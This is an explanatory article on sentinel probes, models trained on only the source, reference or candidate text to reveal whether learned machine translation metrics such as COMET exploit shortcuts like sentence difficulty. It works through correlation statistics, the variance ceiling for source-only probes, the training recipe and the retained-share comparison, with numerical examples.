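# Sentinel probes: testing whether learned evaluation metrics rely on spurious correlations

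## Learned translation metrics and how they can learn shortcuts

Sentinel probes test the models that researchers use to grade machine translation. When a team changes its translation system, having professional translators check thousands of sentences to see whether the output has improved is slow. Most teams therefore rely on an automatic metric, a program that scores each translation. Many current metrics are neural networks trained to imitate scores from human annotators. The probes help show whether such a network learned to judge translations or learned an easier shortcut that produces similar scores.

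A metric can take up to three texts as input: the source, which is the text to translate; the candidate, which is the translation being judged; and the reference, which is a human translation of the same source. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, illustrate the task with the Italian source "Non parliamo italiano" and the candidate "I don't speak Spanish!" A reference might read "We don't speak Italian." The candidate has good fluency but poor adequacy, because it is correct English but gets both the speaker and the language wrong. Nobody could notice these adequacy errors from the candidate alone. Some metrics use only the source and the candidate, a task called quality estimation.

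The example comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which has run a yearly competition among metrics since 2008. Its test sets consist of segments, each a sentence or a short paragraph. A dozen or more systems each produce a candidate translation of every segment. Up to 2025, professional translators wrote the references from scratch. For its latest edition, WMT (2026) switched to references that people made by correcting machine output or that software generated and selected.

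### Human scores

In direct assessment (DA), an annotator reads a translation and rates it on a scale from 0 to 100. The annotator gives no reasons.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and record the error's category and severity. A fixed formula then adds up the penalties to produce a score. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to annotate. WMT (2025) gives the example of a segment with six major errors, which scores –30. Because the penalties are summed, a long segment can lose more points than a short one.

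The third kind of score, HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate), measures how much editing a translation needs. A post-editor corrects the candidate with as few changes as possible, and the score is the number of words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, divided by the length of the corrected version. Turning "I don't speak Spanish" into "We don't speak Italian" replaces two words out of four, for an HTER of 0.5. Unlike with DA, a lower score is better.

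WMT recently moved to Error Span Annotation (ESA), a hybrid of DA and MQM. Annotators first mark the errors, then set a slider between 0 and 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". WMT (2026) adopted a contrastive version, in which annotators see three systems' outputs at once.

All of these scores are noisy. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) had ten professional annotators rate the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. A metric trained on such scores fits the annotators' individual taste and strictness along with translation quality.

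### Learned metrics, non-learned metrics and prompted judges

For the purposes of a probe, what matters about a metric is whether anyone fitted it to human scores.

Non-learned metrics are not trained on human quality ratings. BLEU counts the word sequences that the candidate and reference share and penalises candidates that are too short. chrF compares sequences of characters, and TER counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference. BERTScore and YiSi-1 also belong to this class, although they use a neural network. Both compare words using vectors from a pretrained language model that was not trained on quality ratings.

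A learned metric is a model trained to predict human scores. COMET-22 uses a multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, to turn the source, candidate and reference into vectors, then computes a score from them. It was trained on DA scores from the 2017 to 2019 WMT competitions and on another corpus of rated translations. MetricX-24 starts from a larger model and is trained first on DA scores, then mainly on MQM scores. XCOMET is trained on the marked error spans as well as the overall score.

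Prompted judges are general-purpose language models instructed to grade translations, with no fine-tuning on human scores. GEMBA-MQM, for instance, prompts GPT-4 to produce an MQM-style assessment. A metric fine-tuned on human scores is a learned metric, whatever the size or type of its underlying model. MetricX-25, for example, is a learned metric built by fine-tuning the language model Gemma 3 on DA and MQM scores.

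Learned metrics led the WMT competition in 2024. They no longer do. In the 2026 results that Tencent's team reproduces, which cover eight language pairs, the prompted judge Gemini 3.6 Flash reached an average agreement with humans of 0.830, against 0.746 for chrF, 0.736 for COMET-22 and 0.681 for XCOMET. (Prompting alone is no guarantee: a judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B came in at 0.697, below chrF.)

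Fitting a learned metric is ordinary regression. The training data consist of n graded translations, each with a source sᵢ, a candidate cᵢ, a reference rᵢ and a human score yᵢ. The metric f predicts a score from the texts, and training adjusts the parameters of f to reduce the mean squared error:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ( f(sᵢ, cᵢ, rᵢ) − yᵢ )²

The prediction that minimises this quantity is the average human score of all translations with the same input features. The formula treats a low score the same way whether a mistranslation or something else caused it. If a feature of the text tends to accompany low scores, using it reduces the error, so training pushes the parameters towards using it. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers expect a metric to learn how omissions, additions and other errors affect the score,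 but it can just as well learn to rely on a translation's length or the number of names in it.

### How researchers grade the metrics

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human scores on translations it did not train on. At the system level, they average each translation system's scores and check whether the metric ranks the systems as the annotators did. At the segment level, they compare scores for individual translations. Shortcuts that depend on the source can improve a metric's agreement with human scores at the segment level. They have little effect at the system level, because every system translates the same sources and marking down certain source sentences lowers all the averages equally.

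Two statistics recur throughout the literature. Pearson correlation measures how closely metric scores x and human scores y follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

It runs from –1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Kendall correlation uses only the order of the scores. It takes every pair of translations and counts the pairs that metric and annotators rank the same way (C), the pairs they rank in opposite ways (D), the pairs tied only in the human scores (H) and the pairs tied only in the metric scores (M):

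τ = (C − D) / √( (C + D + H)(C + D + M) )

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) note in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that Pearson is sensitive to outliers, while Kendall penalises misordering two nearly equal translations as much as misordering a good one and a terrible one. Kendall also gives no credit for a correctly predicted tie, which matters with MQM because many translations have no errors and share the top score. From 2023 to 2025, WMT therefore used a related statistic, pairwise accuracy with tie calibration. The organisers choose how small a difference in metric scores counts as a tie, then calculate the share of pairs, including ties, on which the metric and annotators agree.

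Whichever statistic they choose, researchers must also decide which translations to compare with which. There are three options:

- **Pooled correlation** puts all translations of all sources into one calculation.
- **Within-source correlation** compares only translations of the same source, and then averages the results over sources.
- **Within-system correlation** compares only translations by the same system, and then averages over systems.

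The choice arose because annotation changed. In the early WMT competitions, annotators ranked up to five translations of one sentence, so every comparison was within a source. DA and MQM scored each translation separately, which made it possible to compare translations of different sentences. Perrella and colleagues recount that the organisers pooled in 2021, tried all three groupings in 2022 and returned to pooling for Pearson correlation in 2023.

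Nearly all the comparisons in a pooled correlation are between translations of different sentences. DiIanni and Deutsch prove that the Pearson correlation of a set of scores equals the Pearson correlation of all the pairwise differences between them. With 20 systems and 500 sources, fewer than two in a thousand of those pairs are translations of the same source. Within-system correlation has no such pairs, because it uses only one translation of each source.

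There is still a case for pooling. Someone who wants to publish every translation above a certain score and send the rest to an editor needs scores that mean the same thing across sentences, and within-source correlation cannot test for that. Within-source correlation also relies on very few data points per source. If every translation of a sentence is perfect except for one with a trivial slip, that translation's score becomes an extreme outlier in the sentence's correlation. To address this, DiIanni and Deutsch take the score differences between translations of the same source and compute one Pearson correlation over all of them. WMT used a version of this statistic in 2026.

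### The named-entity shortcut

Perrella and colleagues illustrate the danger with a metric that marks a translation down solely because it contains many named entities, such as people, places and organisations. Sentences full of names may well be harder to translate, so systems make more mistakes in them and annotators give them lower scores on average. The metric would then agree with the annotators to some degree without checking whether any name was translated correctly.

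To illustrate the effect, suppose systems A, B and C each translate three sentences. Annotators rate the translations from 0 to 100, and a metric starts at 100 and subtracts 10 for every name. All three systems keep all the names.

| Sentence | Names | Human score, A | Human score, B | Human score, C | Metric score, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
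| 3 | 5 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The pooled correlation between metric and annotators is 0.90 by Pearson and 0.85 by Kendall. The average Pearson correlation within systems is 0.98. Within sources, the metric gives the three translations of each sentence the same score, so the correlation is undefined, and researchers count it as zero. For the third sentence, the annotators scored A twenty points above B, but the metric scores them equally.

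The same numbers show why training would encourage this. A model that always predicted the overall average of the human scores would have a total squared error of 1,700. A model that predicted the right average for each sentence, but ignored the differences among that sentence's translations, would reduce the error to 300. This removes about four fifths of the error without comparing any translation with its source. On real data, a model has to estimate those averages from the text, so the reduction will be smaller, but training will still favor this approach.

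In this example, the number of names is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts human scores in the data but does not itself make a translation good or bad. The correlation can be real, but relying on it makes the metric underrate excellent translations of sentences full of names. The shortcut also fails when someone uses the metric to pick the best of several translations of one sentence, which is a common use. Freitag and colleagues list ranking translations of the same source as one of a metric's two main uses, and some developers then train translation systems on the top-ranked outputs.

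Real metrics have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell which features they use by inspecting those parameters. Perrella and colleagues instead trained models to predict human scores from only the source, only the reference, or only the candidate, none of which is enough to judge a translation fairly. If such a model agrees well with the annotators, their scores can be partly predicted without judging the translation, and a learned metric trained on the same kind of scores may be using the same shortcuts.

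## Choosing what each probe sees and training it

Perrella and colleagues gave their source-only, reference-only and candidate-only probes the same task, but a good prediction means something different for each probe because each text contains different information about the translation.

### What each text reveals

A source-only probe gives every translation of a sentence the same score, whether flawless or garbled, because its input doesn't include the translation. At most, it can learn how difficult a source is to translate, meaning how well translations of similar sources usually turn out. Any agreement between its scores and the annotators' comes from shortcuts.

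The same holds for a reference-only probe as long as each source has one reference. But references, unlike sources, reveal the language of the translation. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated the average DA score of every language pair in the WMT data up to 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, translations from English averaged 0.84 into German and 0.51 into Gujarati. A source-only probe that receives an English sentence cannot distinguish these two cases, while a reference-only probe can learn to give Gujarati low scores. This raises the probe's correlation only when a researcher pools several language pairs. Perrella and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the correlation for each pair separately.

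The candidate-only probe is harder to interpret because it sees the text being judged, which gives it some legitimate evidence. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, point out that this evidence is largely enough to judge fluency but not adequacy. DiIanni and Deutsch accordingly suppose that the probe mainly picks up errors of fluency and style.

A candidate-only probe can pick up more than fluency. A candidate inherits its length, topic and names from the source, so a model can estimate the source's difficulty without seeing it. Clumsy wording may also suggest a weak translation system, which probably makes errors of meaning too. Perrella and colleagues expect their candidate-only probe to use spurious correlations alongside fluency, and a small example suggests that it does. Sapienza NLP's *MT Sentinel Metrics*, their research group's download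 page for the probe, shows its scores for two lines from *The Wizard of Oz*. "There's no place like home" gets 0.54, and "Toto, I've a feeling we're not in Kansas anymore" gets 0.30. Both lines are faultless English and neither comes with a source, so fluency hardly accounts for the gap. The second line is longer and contains two names, but one pair of sentences is not enough to tell which feature lowered the score.

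### The ceiling for a source-only probe

Since a source-only probe cannot distinguish between translations of the same sentence, its correlation with human scores has an upper limit. The limit depends on how much of the variation in the scores lies between sources. Write y for the human score of a translation and μ(s) for the mean human score of all translations of source s. The variance of the scores then splits into two parts:

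Var(y) = Var( μ(s) ) + average over sources of Var( y within s )

The first part measures how far apart the sources' means are, and the second measures how far translations of the same source are from that source's mean. B, the between-source share of the variance, is the first part divided by the total.

Under squared error, the best prediction a source-only probe can make is μ(s), the average for its input. To see what this means for the correlation, take any source-only probe g(s). Within a source, g(s) is constant and the deviations of the human scores from μ(s) average out to zero. They therefore contribute nothing to the covariance, and Cov(g, y) equals Cov(g, μ). Dividing by the standard deviations gives

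r(g, y) = r(g, μ) × √B

The factor r(g, μ) measures how well the probe has learned the difficulty of the sources. It cannot exceed 1, so no source-only probe can have a pooled correlation above √B. The same limit applies to a reference-only probe within one language pair, because its score is also constant for each source.

Suppose three sources have three translations each, with MQM-style scores where 0 is perfect:

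| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Pooled Pearson | Within-source Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 0, –1, –2 | –3, –4, –5 | –6, –7, –8 | | |
| Perfect source-only probe | –1, –1, –1 | –4, –4, –4 | –7, –7, –7 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Metric that ranks every trio correctly | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Metric that ranks every trio backwards | –2, –1, 0 | –5, –4, –3 | –8, –7, –6 | 0.80 | –1 |

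The nine human scores have a mean of –4, and their squared deviations add up to 60. Differences between the source means account for 54 of this, and differences within sources account for 6. B is therefore 0.9, and the ceiling is √0.9, or about 0.95. A perfect source-only probe reaches this ceiling even though it can't rank translations of the same sentence.

The metric in the next row has only that ability. It puts every trio in the right order, but its scores don't reflect that the third source is harder than the first, so it can only account for the remaining tenth of the variance. Its pooled correlation is √0.1, or 0.32. The probe also scores higher under Kendall correlation, with 0.87 against the metric's 0.29. The metric in the last row gives the highest score to the worst translation of every sentence, yet its pooled correlation is 0.80 because its scores reflect which sentences are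 hard.

A metric that has only within-source information can reach a pooled correlation of at most √(1 – B), where B is the share of variance that lies between sources. When B is more than half, a perfect difficulty estimator has a higher pooled correlation than a perfect within-source ranker.

Real data are less extreme than the example. The formula also turns a probe's correlation into a lower bound on the share of variance between sources. On the WMT 2023 Chinese–English data, the source-only probe of Perrella and colleagues had a pooled correlation of 0.54, so at least 0.54², or about 29 percent, of the variance lay between sources.

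Calculating B from the variance of each source's average human score in a test set overestimates B, because each average includes the scores it is supposed to predict. If sources had no influence on the scores and each had 12 translations, chance alone would make the averages differ enough to give a B of about 1/12, and hence an apparent ceiling of 0.29. One remedy is to predict each translation's score from the average score of the *other* translations of the same source, which slightly underestimates B. The other is to estimate the variance within sources, divide it by the number of translations per source, and subtract the result from the variance of the averages.

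*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) uses source-only models to find texts that are hard to translate, and measures a ceiling on the WMT 2024 data. It gives each source the average of its human scores over all translation systems and target languages, then checks how well this average predicts the individual scores. It uses Kendall correlation within systems, so √B does not apply exactly, but the average plays the same role.

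| Predictor | ESA scores | MQM scores |
|---|---|---|
| True average for the source | 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Source-only probe, retrained on more data | 0.182 | 0.246 |
| Original source-only probe | 0.175 | 0.235 |
| Length of the source | 0.121 | 0.222 |

On the ESA data, the retrained probe's correlation of 0.18 is small, but it is about four fifths of the 0.224 ceiling. On the MQM data, the probe reaches about three fifths of the ceiling. The MQM ceiling is somewhat too high because each source has only 15 to 19 translations per target language, so each score has more weight in its own average. In the ESA data, the English sources have about a hundred translations each.

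Proietti and colleagues also calculated the average separately for each target language, which raised the ceiling from 0.224 to 0.301 for ESA and from 0.404 to 0.430 for MQM. A source-only probe could therefore do better if it also received the name of the target language. Whether to supply the name depends on whether the metric under test can identify the language. Most metrics can do so from the candidate, so a probe without the name underestimates what they could learn about difficulty.

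There is no comparable way to measure a ceiling for the candidate-only probe, because nearly every candidate occurs only once in the data, so its average score is just its single score.

### Why not delete inputs from a finished metric?

Training a new model avoids a problem with the simpler test of deleting the candidate from a finished metric's input and checking whether its scores still agree with the annotators. The metric's training never determined how it should score an input with no candidate.

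The named-entity example makes this concrete. Suppose human scores fall by 10 points for every name, and translations always keep all the names. A metric might calculate

score = 100 + a × (names in the source) + b × (names in the candidate)

The two counts are always equal in the training data, so any a and b that add up to –10 fit equally well. One metric might have a = –10 and b = 0, another a = 0 and b = –10, and a third a = 10 and b = –20. All three score any real translation identically. With the candidate deleted, however, the first still subtracts 10 points per name, the second gives every source 100, and the third adds 10 points per name. The test would therefore give different results for metrics that behave identically in use. A model trained on the source alone has only one weight to fit, and that weight is always –10.

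Statisticians know this problem from tabular data. A popular way to measure how much a model depends on a variable is to shuffle that variable's values between rows and see how much worse the predictions become. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a dataset also records sex, shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They simulated data with ten variables of known importance, two of which were strongly correlated. For random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above three other variables that were equally important, and often above one that was more important. When no variables were correlated, the ranking was correct. The shuffled rows were far from anything in the training data, so the models' predictions there were mostly artifacts of the learning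 method. One remedy Hooker and Mentch recommend is to remove the variable and retrain the model.

A source and its translation depend on each other far more than two columns in a table usually do, so the warning applies even more strongly here. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, for example, Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET-22 empty translations, which should score 0 under the DA guidelines. For English to German, the average score was 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a real translation system. CometKiwi, a related quality estimation metric, averaged 0.537 on empty translations from German to English, and it scored 8 of 550 real translations below an empty one. The scores for empty translations also varied with the source.

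That variation resembles what a source-only probe would produce, and Zouhar and colleagues connect it with a learned bias about the difficulty of the source. They also say that COMET's training data probably contained no empty candidates. If so, the variation may come as much from arbitrary behaviour on unusual inputs as from anything the metric does with real translations. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem, in which existing metrics handle partial translations badly, and solves it by training a metric on them.

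The altered inputs can be made less strange. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes ways of shuffling that keep the new rows close to the real data, which identify the important variables much better than free shuffling. For translation, one could swap in a source of similar length and subject, but it would still be the wrong source, and a competent metric should give the translation a lower score for that reason alone.

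Some metrics can do without an input because their developers trained them that way. *UniTE* (2022) presents one model that accepts the candidate with the source, with the reference, or with both. Leaving out the reference is then a normal use. But none of the three modes leaves out the candidate, so UniTE cannot serve as a source-only probe in the sense used here. (Its developers do speak of "source-only evaluation", by which they mean quality estimation.)

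Altering the inputs of a finished metric is still useful for a different purpose, which is to find out which input the metric reacts to. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. For German to English, COMET's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 with the wrong source and to 0.43 with the wrong reference. Across the whole dataset, replacing the reference had more than ten times the effect of replacing the source, and it had the larger effect in 99.5 percent of examples. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025), which also fed shuffled sources to finished metrics, similarly suggests that one of them may give the source much less weight than the reference.

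Replacing the source does not show whether COMET relies on shortcuts based on source difficulty, because clues to that difficulty remain in the candidate and the reference. Long sentences tend to have long translations, and names in the source reappear in both texts. COMET could still give candidates lower scores because they are long or full of names. The swap does reveal a separate, serious weakness, which is that COMET's score hardly depends on how well the candidate matches the source.

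### Training a probe

The recipe of Perrella and colleagues closely follows that of COMET-22. Each probe uses XLM-RoBERTa large, the bigger version of the multilingual language model that COMET-22 also builds on. The tokenizer, which cuts the text into pieces for the model, puts a special token at the front. The model turns every token into a vector, and the vector of this first token, called e below, serves as a summary of the whole text. A small network then converts it into a score:

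h₁ = tanh( W₁e + b₁ )

h₂ = tanh( W₂h₁ + b₂ )

score = W₃h₂ + b₃

The vector h₁ has 512 numbers and h₂ has 128. At each training step, dropout sets a random tenth of the numbers in both vectors to zero, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one number.

Training minimises the squared error between predicted and human scores, in two stages. The probe makes one pass through the DA scores from 2017 to 2020, then one through the MQM scores up to 2022. DA scores are far more plentiful, but the probe will have to predict MQM scores. Both stages use the RAdam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.000001. Each parameter update uses 16 texts, processed in two batches of 8. Perrella and colleagues tested the probes on data from 2023.

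For the source-only probe, the training data contain the same source many times with different scores, one for each translation. Proietti and colleagues, who followed the same procedure for their newer versions, treat every pair of source and score as a separate example. This might look like contradictory training data, but averaging the scores first would lead to the same best prediction. If a source has n scores with mean ȳ, and the probe predicts g for it, the squared error is

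Σⱼ ( g – yⱼ )² = n ( g – ȳ )² + Σⱼ ( yⱼ – ȳ )²

The last term does not depend on g, so training can reduce only the first term, by moving g towards the mean. The factor n gives more weight to sources with more scores, and a researcher who averages each source's scores before training should keep that weight.

The newer versions change one detail. Some of the MQM data have scores from three annotators for each translation. Perrella and colleagues averaged these scores, whereas Proietti and colleagues keep all three as separate examples. They estimate that training takes about three hours for the DA stage and one for the MQM stage on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Because training is this quick, there is little reason to prefer deleting inputs.

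Sapienza NLP has also released trained probes. *SENTINEL-SRC-MQM* is the source-only probe after both training stages, and *SENTINEL-REF-DA* is a reference-only probe trained only in the DA stage. The DA versions better match a metric such as COMET-22, which was not trained on MQM scores.

### Matching the probe to the metric

A probe estimates what a metric could have learned from part of its input, so it should be as similar to the metric as possible. The underlying language model matters because a weaker one may miss patterns that a stronger one learns. XLM-RoBERTa is a fair choice for testing COMET-22. MetricX-24 is larger and may learn more from the source than an XLM-RoBERTa probe can, so a low score from that probe would be inconclusive. Fine-tuning MetricX-24's own starting model on sources alone is a better test.

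The training data matter even more, because a shortcut is a property of the data. Zouhar and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately introducing a shortcut. They trained a version of COMET on candidates that began with the year of the WMT competition they came from. Average human scores in that data had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. When they put different years in front of the same test translations, the average predicted score was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021". A candidate-only probe could also have learned this rule, but only if it was trained on the same year-labelled data. A probe trained on ordinary WMT data would not have revealed the flaw in that metric.

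Each probe also needs several training runs with different random seeds. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. The retrained probe in the table above beat the original by 0.007 on ESA scores and 0.011 on MQM scores. Proietti and colleagues tested the differences between methods for statistical significance, but such tests account only for chance in the selection of test sentences. One would have to repeat both runs with different seeds to find out whether the additional training data helped or one run simply went better than the other.

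### Undertrained probes and leaked sources

A probe may score low because the text contains little information about the human scores, or merely because the probe has not learned to use it. In the three-source example, suppose a half-trained probe predicts –3, –5 and –4 instead of the true means –1, –4 and –7. It correctly ranks the first source as the easiest but reverses the order of the other two. Its correlation with the true means is 0.5, so its pooled correlation with the human scores is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.47. Squaring this figure to estimate the between-source share of the variance would give 22 percent, when the real share is 90 percent.

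Three checks help to catch this. First, the error on held-out data should have stopped falling by the end of training, which may not happen after a single pass at a very low learning rate. Second, the probe should beat simple rules. A neural probe that predicts worse than source length alone has not finished learning. Third, researchers can plant a shortcut on purpose, like the year labels of Zouhar and colleagues, and see whether the probe learns it.

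Leaked sources cause the opposite error. If translations of the same sentence appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can memorise how well that sentence's translations scored. Suppose that in the three-source example the first two translations of each source go into the training set and the third into the test set. A probe that memorises the training averages predicts –0.5, –3.5 and –6.5. The test scores are –2, –5 and –8, so the correlation is 1.00. The probe has only learned to recognise three sentences, and its correlation would be just as high if no feature of a text were related to its difficulty.

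A random split of WMT data almost guarantees such leaks. The 2024 ESA data has 634 English sources, each translated 11 to 16 times into each of eight languages, for a total of 103 translations per source. If a researcher sets aside a random tenth of the translations for testing, about 93 translations of every test source remain in the training data. Splitting by language pair does not help either. Zouhar and colleagues note that the Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese test sets of 2023 all start from the same English sentences, so a source-only probe trained on one and tested on another would be tested on sources it was trained on.

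The split therefore has to keep each source and all its translations, in every language, on the same side. Keeping entire documents together is safer still, because neighbouring sentences share a subject and a style. For reference-only and candidate-only probes, the researcher should also check for repeated texts in the target language. The simplest solution is to train on earlier years and test on a later one, as Perrella and colleagues did, provided the later test set does not reuse old texts. Proietti and colleagues trained one of their probes on data that included the 2024 test set, so they left that probe out of their comparison on that test set.

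## Comparing a half-input predictor with a full-input one

A probe's correlation with human scores is hard to interpret on its own. A source-only probe that reaches 0.40 is alarming if a model that reads everything reaches 0.42, and less so if that model reaches 0.80. The first comparison to run is therefore with a model of the same architecture, trained on the same scores, that receives the complete input. Dividing the two correlations gives the retained share:

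retained share = r(half-input model, human scores) / r(full-input model, human scores)

Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, made this comparison for quality estimation four years before Perrella and colleagues introduced sentinel probes. They took the idea from natural language inference, where models could often predict whether one sentence follows from another from the second alone. An ensemble of pretrained language models had just won WMT's 2019 quality estimation competition, beating the neural baseline by 42.9 percent for English–German and 127.7 percent for English–Russian. Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether such models had learned to judge translations.

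### The 2018 and 2019 data

Each of Sun and colleagues' eight datasets contained technical or scientific text translated by a single system, either neural or an older statistical one. Professional translators had corrected the output, and their corrections determined each translation's HTER score, which was capped at 1. For 2019, they used the official test sets of about 1,000 sentences. The 2018 test sets were not public, so they split the public training data at random.

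Sun and colleagues' main model was multilingual BERT, an earlier relative of XLM-RoBERTa. One version took the source and the candidate as input, joined by a separator, and the others took only one of the two. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each version separately, in five training runs, and averaged the correlations. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of model, on 17 hand-designed features.

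| Data | BERT, full input | Source only retains | Candidate only retains | SVM, full input | Source only retains | Candidate only retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 German–English, statistical | 0.697 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 0.342 | 62.3% | 57.6% |
| 2018 English–Czech, statistical | 0.609 | 88.2% | 96.1% | 0.398 | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| 2018 English–German, neural | 0.456 | 92.5% | 88.4% | 0.290 | 63.4% | 78.6% |
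| 2018 English–German, statistical | 0.597 | 71.2% | 100.3% | 0.326 | 113.2% | 100.0% |
| 2018 English–Latvian, neural | 0.621 | 68.8% | 77.3% | 0.273 | 52.4% | 60.8% |
| 2018 English–Latvian, statistical | 0.509 | 82.5% | 93.9% | 0.311 | 38.6% | 51.5% |
| 2019 English–German, neural | 0.423 | 94.6% | 90.5% | – | – | – |
| 2019 English–Russian, neural | 0.439 | 75.2% | 95.9% | – | – | – |

On five of the eight datasets, BERT retained at least 90 percent of its performance without seeing the source. On the 2019 English–German data, it retained 94.6 percent without seeing the translation it was supposed to judge. The losses were larger for German–English and for neural English–Latvian. The SVM usually lost more than BERT, but its full-input correlations were so low that this is little reason to prefer it.

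The random splits of the 2018 data may have helped the half-input models, because near-identical sentences from one manual could end up in both the training and test sets. That can't explain the 2019 results, which come from official test sets. The team that won in 2019 had noticed something similar. When labelling individual words as right or wrong, it got its best results by ignoring the source for words in the translation and ignoring the translation for words in the source.

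### How to misread the retained share

The source's 94.6 percent and the candidate's 90.5 percent add up to about 185 percent, so they can't be each input's share of the prediction.

Correlations do not add up to 100 percent even when the two texts carry entirely separate information. Suppose a score is the sum of two independent cues of equal variance, one visible only in the source and the other only in the candidate. Each half-input model then has a correlation of √½, or 0.71, with the score, so the retained shares add up to 141 percent and their squares to 100 percent. For the 2019 English–German data, the squared shares add up to 171 percent, so the two texts must largely duplicate each other's information. This overlap is expected because a long source usually has a long translation and the same menu names appear in both.

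A rough calculation shows how much they overlap. Let a and b be the correlations of the two half-input models with the human scores, and c the correlation between their predictions. The best weighted sum of the two predictions has a squared correlation of

R² = ( a² + b² – 2abc ) / ( 1 – c² )

Here a is 0.400 and b is 0.383. If the predictions were independent, combining them would give a correlation of 0.55. For the combination to reach only 0.423, the full model's correlation, c must be at least about 0.72.

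The retained shares can also add up to far less than 100 percent. Suppose each source mentions either day or night, each candidate does too, and all four combinations are equally common. Annotators give 100 points when the two match and 0 when they don't. Neither text alone predicts the score, but together they determine it. Detecting adequacy errors also requires comparing the two texts, so high retained shares suggest that such errors explain little of what the full model has learned to predict.

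The share also depends on how good the full model is. In the German–English data, the source alone retained only 62 percent, even though its correlation of 0.43 was higher than the 0.40 that gave 94.6 percent for English–German. The share was lower because the German–English full model was much better. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Translation Quality Estimation with Bias Mitigation*, later trained stronger models on the 2019 English–German data. An existing design called TransQuest reached 0.53 with multilingual BERT and additional pretraining on translated sentence pairs. Compared with that model, a source-only correlation of 0.40 is a share of 75 percent, though a fair comparison would give the source-only model the same improvements. Researchers should therefore report both correlations along with their ratio.

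Small differences between the two correlations are hard to distinguish from sampling error. With 1,000 test sentences, a correlation of 0.42 has a standard error of about 0.026, which is larger than the 0.023 gap between the full and source-only models. Testing both models on the same sentences makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that, but a source-only model that reaches 95 percent of the full model's correlation may still be indistinguishable from one that reaches 100 percent.

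Sun and colleagues called the datasets "cheatable". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2022) objected in *PreQuEL* that a source-only model need not be cheating. Each dataset contained the output of only one translation system, so the source determined the candidate. A sufficiently good model could predict the system's translation and judge it. With one translation per source, all the variance lies between sources, so the source-only ceiling from the previous section is in principle perfect prediction of the scores, apart from annotator noise.

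Their own results suggest that real models mostly do something simpler, which is to learn which sentences are hard for translation systems in general. They trained a source-only model to predict COMET's scores for translations by one system, Marian, and tested it on translations by another, from Facebook. The correlation fell only from 0.652 to 0.610, and it should have fallen further if the model had mainly been imitating Marian. Don-Yehiya and colleagues still agree that a quality estimation model shouldn't ignore part of its input, and they recommend training and testing on several systems' translations of each source.

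### Skewed scores and telltale words

Sun and colleagues examined why the scores were so easy to predict. Most translations in the 2019 data needed almost no editing, so a model could achieve a low error by rarely predicting that a translation was bad. Of the English–German test sentences, 15.8 percent had an HTER above 0.3, but BERT predicted a value that high for only about one in seven of these. Some of this underprediction is normal for a weak predictor. If a model minimises squared error and its predictions have a correlation of 0.42 with the human scores, the predictions should spread only 0.42 times as widely as those scores. Missing most of the bad translations therefore shows that the model is weak, but not that it uses a shortcut.

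The vocabulary gave more specific clues. To find words that accompany good scores, Sun and colleagues used normalised pointwise mutual information. For a word w and the group g of translations with an HTER below 0.1, it is

NPMI(w, g) = log( P(w, g) / ( P(w) P(g) ) ) / ( –log P(w, g) )

The value is 0 if the word is equally common inside and outside the group, and 1 if the two always occur together. These were the top four for English–German:

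| In the German translation | Share of translations containing it | Share of those with HTER below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ” (quotation mark) | 37.1% | 73.6% |
| > | 7.1% | 88.8% |
| wählen (choose) | 21.1% | 78.0% |
| klicken (click) | 13.2% | 82.8% |

The sentences came from IT manuals full of instructions like "Click X to go to Y", which systems translate well, so a model can get a fair number of scores right by checking for a quotation mark.

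How much a cue helps depends on how common good translations are overall. Suppose 60 percent of all the German outputs had an HTER below 0.1. Then 52 percent of the outputs without a quotation mark would score below 0.1, compared with 73.6 percent of those with one, and the mark alone would have a correlation of 0.21 with scoring below 0.1. In the English–Czech data, "go" was one of the top words, although only 22.9 percent of the translations containing it scored below 0.1. The word can only be a favourable sign if good translations were even rarer in the rest of the data.

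### MLQE and the switch to direct assessment

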